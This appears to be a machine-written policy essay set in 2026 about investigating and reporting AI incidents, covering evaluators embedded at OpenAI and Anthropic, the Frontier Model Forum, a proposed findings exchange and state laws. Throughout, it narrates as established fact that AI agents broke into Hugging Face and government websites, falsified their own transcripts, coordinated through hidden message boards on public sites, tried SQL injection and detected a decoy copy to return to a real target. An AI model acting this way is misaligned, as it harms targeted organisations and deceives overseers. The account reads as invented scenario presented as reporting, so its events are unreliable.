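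METR was honest to admit this, and the report doesn't read as if OpenAI dictated it. It contradicts the company's first account of the motive and reports the falsified transcripts. However, few people will read all 91 pages, so emphasis and tone strongly affect what the public learns. Outsiders can't compare the drafts to see what changed, so publishing OpenAI's comments, with any secrets removed, would have helped. METR also calls the exercise an "excellent precedent", but its investigators hope to be invited again, so it is hard to know how much weight to give that praise.

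METR had no fee to lose, but it could lose access, which matters at least as much to an organisation that studies AI companies from the inside. Reviewers of American audit firms faced a similar pressure to be lenient, because some firms changed reviewers after a bad opinion. A contract for continuing access could reduce this pressure on METR.

### How a statutory investigator would have worked

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate a plane crash without an invitation. Congress funds it, and the law lets it inspect the evidence and issue subpoenas for records and testimony. An AI investigator with the same powers, rather than OpenAI, would have decided which weeks to examine. It could have demanded the transcripts from May onwards and questioned the staff who let the test continue on 27 June, though it might still have had to wait for some of the records and couldn't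 have recovered any that the agents had destroyed.

The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates, because they know their equipment best. It appoints the airline, the manufacturer and others as "parties", whose experts help to gather the facts. It keeps their lawyers and insurers out, and its own staff write the analysis. Parties can propose conclusions in submissions that the public can normally read. The NTSB can also cut off a party's access to information from the investigation, whereas OpenAI controlled its investigators' access. In 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access after the company gave reporters details of the investigation into a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX.

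Hugging Face published its own report, and readers have to piece the story together from several accounts. Under a party system, it could have worked alongside OpenAI in a single investigation. But under that system, a manufacturer that expects lawsuits has a reason to steer the investigators towards someone else's mistakes.

Publication also works differently. The NTSB normally releases its factual evidence, with some exceptions, along with a final report on the probable cause. For example, it can't release cockpit audio, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. OpenAI's limit on extracts from the agents' reasoning is similar, but OpenAI set that limit itself, whereas Congress made the cockpit rule. The law also stops people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's final report as evidence, which partly addresses companies' fear of candid written findings.

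METR and Redwood published their findings 44 days after the attack ended, while a full NTSB investigation often takes more than a year. Developers replace their models every few months, so a report that arrived in late 2027 might describe systems that nobody uses any more. The NTSB partly solves this problem by publishing preliminary findings, usually within about a month.

A new agency would also struggle to find people who can make sense of thousands of agents' transcripts. It could hire METR and Redwood to do that work. They would then have the agency's legal powers behind them and would not need to worry about whether OpenAI invited them back.

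## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

METR and Redwood could study the Hugging Face breach only as long as OpenAI kept inviting them back. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more lasting arrangement in an essay that urged the industry to slow down. He promised that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators. They would observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Reuters reported that Amodei also wanted them to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

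Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day to match this with "employee-like access". A few days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a dangerous model, much as the FAA can refuse to approve an aircraft. Anthropic could carry out the weaker September promise without waiting for Congress, but the company would choose the evaluators itself, and no agency would act on their findings.

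OpenAI soon published its own principles for assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the developer time to fix a problem before the evaluators publish it. This delay is sensible if the finding would show attackers how to break in. It is harder to justify for a finding that, say, managers overrule the safety staff, since nobody could exploit that and publicity might get it fixed.

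### Faculty at Anthropic

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work. In October Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already had commercial ties through a joint business group they have run since December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In September a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

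Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small firm might not survive it. But the people who run the two companies' joint business would still have a reason to fear a harsh report from Faculty. Arthur Andersen was also a large firm, and its size didn't keep it independent of Enron. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which is a good reason to publish the terms before the first report.

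### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is a better example of what deep access can achieve. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work began before Amodei's promise and is separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It studied test results for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. However, it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

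METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's was higher because its access let it include models that the public hadn't seen. Some employees had said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

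Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, METR could tell readers that OpenAI had removed almost nothing important to METR's conclusions.

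McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the danger METR is worried about. This argument is strong for this subject, because evidence about what makes AI research faster is close to a set of instructions for speeding it up. But it doesn't follow that only METR and Anthropic should see the evidence. A second evaluator or a government body could read the full version and say publicly whether METR had interpreted it fairly.

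METR also disagreed with part of a risk report that its host, Anthropic, had published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

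### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had pilot agreements with four organisations. Each will examine a different part of OpenAI's safety work.

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) breaks this into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI was using the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide relevant code, data and training records, and let the team question checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI limits access to particular claims, models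 and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will publish two reports. It knows the models well because it has done joint research with OpenAI on the same subject, but this also means it is evaluating a research partner.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It wants to find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI admits in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the monitoring system, but have not settled its scope.

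Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will assess OpenAI's tests rather than its models. Over six weeks from early December, its staff will check how well those tests detect problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. The staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its report, though it can't publish results about internal-only models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

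Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. They will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps fix a training run is badly placed to judge it afterwards.

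### How far this is from an employee's access

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the programme's four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

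OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that these limits are incompatible with real independence. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism rests mostly on terms that the evaluators published themselves.

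OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects its relationships with outside evaluators to deepen. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides have a point, because the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. To learn whether training rewards a model for deceiving its supervisors, Apollo needs checkpoints and training records far more than office conversation, and it is getting many of them. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Slack messages could be the best evidence for that. Training records wouldn't show, for example, why the leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage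 hadn't heard about the agents' message board.

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At each higher level, they see more and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. A scale like this would make it harder for a developer to call both a short visit and a permanent presence "independent".

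The OpenAI pilots probably belong near the bottom of the scale, because they last weeks or months and the evaluators mostly work from records that OpenAI provides. To rank higher, the pilots would need to give evaluators ways to find what is missing from those records, like the random sample of messages that METR and Redwood used in August to measure the gaps in theirs. An embedded team with its own access to the logs could do this every week without asking OpenAI to assemble the records.

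### The argument over publication

In October Reuters described private negotiations over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, less than a month after their leaders had promised the opposite. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

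Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

This exception could matter a great deal because a new evaluator has no reputation to protect it and needs the work most. If the company must approve its first few reports, it will learn what the company likes before it can publish freely. Anthropic has said it worries that newcomers may misunderstand how its models operate, but it could address this by correcting errors and publishing a reply.

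OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, though it hadn't followed this practice in every project. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The two organisations couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

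The November terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. As with the Hugging Face report, though, a training detail can still be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns by talking to employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo might be able to verify this from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is fair to the company because it prevents a misheard remark from becoming a public accusation. But it works badly for facts that exist only in people's memories,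 such as why a manager ignored a warning.

The evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in their September letter, which more than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They wanted independent control of their findings, broad access to the developers, protection from retaliation and the limit on other business with the developer. The November agreements partly meet the first two. It is hard to tell from a contract for six weeks or four months whether an evaluator is protected from retaliation, because a developer that dislikes a report can choose not to renew the contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

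### Secrets and working for two developers

The companies' main fear is that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that measures under discussion included having employees observe embedded teams at work and banning evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who has spent four months reading one company's training records could unintentionally reveal which ideas worked just by asking a competitor's engineers an unusually well-informed question.

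In the July test of OpenAI's monitors, company staff accompanied the two researchers on site, who used laptops that never left the premises. The laptops protect secrets and interfere little with the review. Escorts interfere more, because an engineer won't readily admit to a dangerous shortcut while a colleague from another department is listening. A developer could have its staff watch when evaluators handle model files but leave the room during interviews.

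The ban's effects would depend heavily on whether it covered individual evaluators or whole organisations. A large consultancy could tolerate a ban on individuals by assigning separate teams to rival developers. Such a ban would be harder on a small nonprofit with only a few people who can do the work.

A ban on whole organisations would do much more damage. METR was already working at Anthropic when its investigators made their last visit to OpenAI in August. A ban covering both projects would have forced METR to give up one of them. Such a ban would also let a developer keep the best evaluators from working with its rivals. OpenAI has engaged METR, Apollo and Transluce for the coming months, and its rivals would have to find other evaluators until those pilots ended.

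Either kind of ban makes it harder to compare companies. Suppose one evaluator finds 12 serious problems in a sample of transcripts from company A, and another finds six in a similar sample from company B. Company A looks twice as bad, but if the first evaluator catches 80% of the problems and the second only 40%, both samples contain 15. To tell whether the companies differ or only the evaluators do, the same people must examine both companies, or both evaluators must examine some of the same transcripts. INPO has less of this problem because its permanent inspectors visit plants at different companies.

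Evaluators could still work at two developers in turn, which would help somewhat, but the models might change so much in between that the comparison would be out of date. A cheaper remedy would be to give every evaluator the same set of old transcripts, with the secrets removed, and publish how many of the known problems each one finds.

In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers, according to Lorica. An evaluator with only one company's data might have little reason to notice how much the estimate depends on which models are included.

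Developers could rely on disclosure and waiting periods instead of a ban. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A wait of a few months might protect the most valuable secrets until they lose some of their value, and would still let an evaluator evaluate several companies over a career.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had all been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

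CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this description and said it remained committed to outside assessment.

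The two accounts could both be true. An employee fired for giving an evaluator a document without permission would have broken a rule on sensitive information and also lost his job over how he communicated with an evaluator. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would have to know what the three had shared, whether the evaluators already had a right to see it, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

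Fair or not, the dismissals could make embedded evaluation less useful, because an employee who notices something alarming now has to consider whether telling METR might end her career. The rules for Apollo's pilot program add to this problem: if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. The company will therefore learn that she wants to talk before she has explained why. NASA, by contrast, protects the names of pilots who report to it.

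OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing a list of subjects that any employee may discuss with an embedded evaluator, and promising not to punish anyone for doing so. It could still dismiss someone who sent model files to a competitor.

All three former employees later criticised the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise and said it would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni said that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why negotiation was needed at all. The three have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but they also know better than almost any outsider what an evaluator would need to see.

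### Who chooses and who pays

The developers chose all these evaluators but pay only some of them. METR relies on donations. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides it with computing power, equipment and desks. Anthropic pays Accenture, but has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

Evaluators funded by donations don't rely on developers for contracts, but they may struggle to grow as fast as the companies they examine. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and that evaluation needs a viable business model. Commercial fees would support a much larger profession, but would also give evaluators a reason to please the developers.

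Some politicians want to create such a profession by law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has passed a law setting up a pilot programme with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. A California bill would have gone further and shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed.

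An essay from the Institute for Law & AI, first published by AI Frontiers, objects to letting developers hire their own certifiers in this way. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk.

Supporters of private certifiers reply that officials understand these systems less well than the developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. This is a good reason to use private experts, but not to let the developer pick them, because a public body could assign the same experts and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. A stronger argument is that evaluators need the company's cooperation to learn anything, and may get less of it if the company doesn't want them there. Bank examiners and crash investigators can do their work when companies don't cooperate,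 but they have legal powers that METR and Apollo lack.

Insurers would need the same scarce experts, just as the nuclear insurer relies on INPO's. An AI insurer would probably hire METR or Apollo, or recruit their staff, and the evaluators would then have to satisfy the insurer rather than the developer. That would be an improvement, because an insurer that accepts an overly favorable report has to pay if there is an accident.

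Insurance works best for accidents that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. AI developers have few past claims to estimate the cost of a rogue agent from, and no insurer could cover the worst outcomes that Amodei and Altman warn about. An insurer with $10 billion to lose would lose all of it whether an accident cost $20 billion or $1 trillion, so it would have no extra financial reason to look for the causes of the larger accident.

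## Channels for reporting AI incidents to rivals, governments and the public

An embedded evaluator works at one company for a few weeks or months, so rival developers, governments and the public depend on someone to tell them when an agent misbehaves elsewhere. By late 2026, a developer could warn its rivals through a trade body, publish its own account or notify a government, but it could often choose to do none of these.

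### The Frontier Model Forum

The oldest of these channels is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 on sharing three kinds of information: weaknesses in a model's defences, threats such as a group trying to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking or at acting without supervision.

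Sharing is voluntary, and the published terms set no deadline. For example, if Anthropic found that a strangely worded chemistry question got past Claude's refusals, it could send the wording to Google, which could then train Gemini to refuse it. Google could use the information only for safety and security. The Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchanges confidential and within antitrust law.

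The Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. But the update gives no figures and no example of one member fixing a fault because another had reported it. The details of how members use the agreement remain unclear, as the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, had also found before the update.

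In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to stop Chinese companies from copying their models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. An unnamed source in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* says American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley billions of dollars in profit a year. The companies also argue that copies may lack the original's safeguards, so this is partly a safety measure. Even here, they have shared only limited information because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows.

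A company has a clear incentive to report someone who is taking its customers. Jailbreaks are also fairly easy to share, since they affect every developer and the person trying to cause harm is an outsider. Reporting that an agent escaped from the company's own test environment is more embarrassing, because the company has to describe its own mistake. The agreement probably covers such an escape, but it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI used it to warn anyone in June, when its staff found agents using an improvised message board.

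In May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, the Frontier Model Forum published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It recommends that developers report serious incidents to governments under precise definitions, and that near misses mostly go through voluntary channels like the Forum's own. The Forum argues that companies would share less if telling a rival about a near miss also triggered a duty to tell a regulator. It also warns that a very broad duty would overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

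Both arguments are reasonable, though they come from the companies that would have to report. Both also depend on voluntary channels working well for near misses, and there is little public evidence that they do.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a more demanding system. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports and look for recurring failures. The alliance is a group of technology companies with more than 120 members, and Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the plan.

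Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists what members would have to report: an AI system getting into someone else's system without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a real target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. A company wouldn't be excused because its agent believed it was in a simulation, as Anthropic's agents might have when they broke into real companies during misconfigured tests.

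Under the draft, a member would tell an affected organisation as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there was a credible risk that their data had leaked, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days.

OpenAI realised on Monday 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Under these rules it would have had to send SAFE a report by 24 July, publish preliminary findings by 19 August and give an account of its repairs by 18 October. It told the public on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August, so the deadlines wouldn't have made much difference to what the public learned. They would have mattered more to other developers, who could have received some technical details in the first week.

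In return for their reports, members would get material they could use directly. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE might publish a test of whether an agent can escape through a particular kind of software, or a rule for detecting such attempts. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, is one of the alliance's leading members.

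SAFE's designers compare it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, but that system mainly collects individuals' written accounts of near misses and does not accept accident reports. SAFE would also ask companies to preserve prompts, credentials and detailed logs of accidents, which is closer to an accident investigation. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software around an agent, which records everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder.

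It would do this without the legal protection that pilots get. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from an AI company, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A lawyer suing a developer could therefore ask for the records it kept to help others learn. TinyFish also objects that SAFE has no independent body to hold the data, whereas pilots' reports go to NASA. The draft promises independent governance, but an organisation that rivals will trust with their logs would be hard to set up.

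The alliance hopes that companies will take part anyway, because security teams are already used to sharing information about attackers. A week after publication, before anyone had to report anything, Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios there had been "very little pushback". However, cybersecurity firms, like the members of the Frontier Model Forum, mostly share information about attacks by outsiders.

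OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents, had not joined the alliance when it proposed SAFE. Hugging Face and other targets could still give SAFE a good deal of information by reporting what the agents did to their systems. A target has no reason to protect the developer, but it can't explain why the agent attacked and may not have noticed failed attacks.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

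Much of what the public knows came from the companies themselves. In September OpenAI said it was reviewing its records and notifying outside organisations "on a rolling basis", starting with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, made a service harder to reach or otherwise harmed a website. It had notified dozens of organisations and published anonymous summaries of what the models had done, according to thezvi in *What Also Happened*.

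These criteria leave out attempts that failed harmlessly. OpenAI also largely lets the affected organisations decide whether to name themselves. This protects a small business that doesn't want customers to know about a break-in, but it also keeps the details of OpenAI's failures out of the news. thezvi accuses the company of disclosing slowly and choosing Friday afternoons to do it, though he accepts that the number of cases is part of the problem. He cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of incidents.

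Outsiders often found evidence of incidents first. Independent researchers discovered that agents linked to OpenAI had used at least ten websites as message boards between May and July, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). The sites included a chemistry wiki and the personal pages of two Polish technology workers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and also found edits by OpenAI's agents.

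On 18 June, an OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes Australian Medicare statistics. The Australian government had to wait until 10 September, 12 weeks later, for OpenAI to notify it, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Officials said the site held no individual medical records and that the underlying Medicare systems were safe.

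In one incident Anthropic disclosed in October, a model in testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy didn't load, it found the real form on the department's website and used that instead. The department didn't process any of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

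Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so it took more than two months to find the mistake and another week or two to report it. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have done little to get the police told sooner. A deliberate search can also miss incidents. When Anthropic reviewed its records in the summer, it found that its models had broken into three organisations, but it missed a fourth case from January, which it disclosed on 9 September.

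Anthropic deserves credit for publishing what its first review missed, since no one outside the company seems to have forced it to. But readers can't tell what proportion of either company's incidents have become public. A developer could help by saying how many agent runs it searched, how it searched them, and how many planted examples the search caught.

### When both sides publish

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a small company that tests AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers, which didn't exist, on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. They searched for hidden pages, impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title, and tried an SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a website in the hope that it will run them. Trajectory redirected the agents to a copy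 of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and returned to it twice.

Trajectory and Epoch each published an account of the incident on the same day in November. Trajectory admitted that its supervision had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should get a website owner's informed consent before a test, monitor the test and report fully afterwards.

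No regulator required either report. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, although both also had reputations to build. It is harder to slant an account when another organisation publishes its own. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face breach contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the motive.

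This pressure on developers works only if the target notices the agents and knows whose they are. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website and then tried an SQL injection, which failed. The department received notice on 25 September, according to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*. There were hints that the agents were OpenAI's, but nobody had confirmed it.

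### Laws that missed the breach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

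State officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The law's wording suggests this is because the agents copied data and code but nobody was hurt. The law covers stolen model weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

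The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This part is more arguable. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but that exception may not apply because ExploitGym tested hacking. Officials would still have had to decide that the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

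The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share lessons with one another. So OpenAI's report may have informed officials without helping any other company.

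New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also apply to frontier developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the act defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, and so misses risks from agents and from smaller models that anyone can download. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers can't see what their downloaded models do on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the companies that deploy models too.

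### Washington and Canberra

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process. The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

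The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. An attack in which an outsider tricks the agent is not mainly a control incident, because the agent isn't the source of the problem. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, and OpenAI's message board of 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, probably would have been one too.

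The practices also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. This definition is much better than California's for learning from failures, but a developer can ignore it. Developers can report both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. They should also keep logs that an agent can't alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

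Australia plans to make reporting compulsory. On 10 November its government announced a new regulator for frontier AI companies, with significant penalties and a duty to report incidents "rapidly". It hasn't yet said what counts as an incident or how quickly companies must report one. On the same day it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare website incident, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). One recommendation is that the government explore "limited use" protections, which limit how officials can use a company's disclosures against it. The announcement of the new law didn't mention these protections.

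### Why near misses are the hardest reports to obtain

Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents. Most laws don't, and companies have good reasons to keep near misses to themselves. If an AI agent breaks into a company, the victim may notice and complain, but often only the developer's logs show a failed attempt. For this reason, Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, thinks near misses would be SAFE's most valuable reports.

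A near-miss report can also hurt the company later, because it proves that the company knew about a danger before an accident. Suppose a report would save four rivals $5 million each. The company that sends it gains almost nothing, since it already knows about the fault. If there is a 5% chance of a later accident in which the report adds $200 million to the damages, sending it costs the company $10 million on average. The company therefore has a financial reason not to send the report, even though its rivals would save $20 million in total.

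Making the report compulsory may not change this. If the fine is $1 million and the chance that anyone discovers the omission is 2%, a company that doesn't report would pay $20,000 on average. The fine would have to be $500 million to outweigh the legal risk of reporting. The real gap between the expected fine and that risk is probably smaller, because a court could often find evidence of the same knowledge in the company's emails. Even so, the company's lawyers may advise against writing another document.

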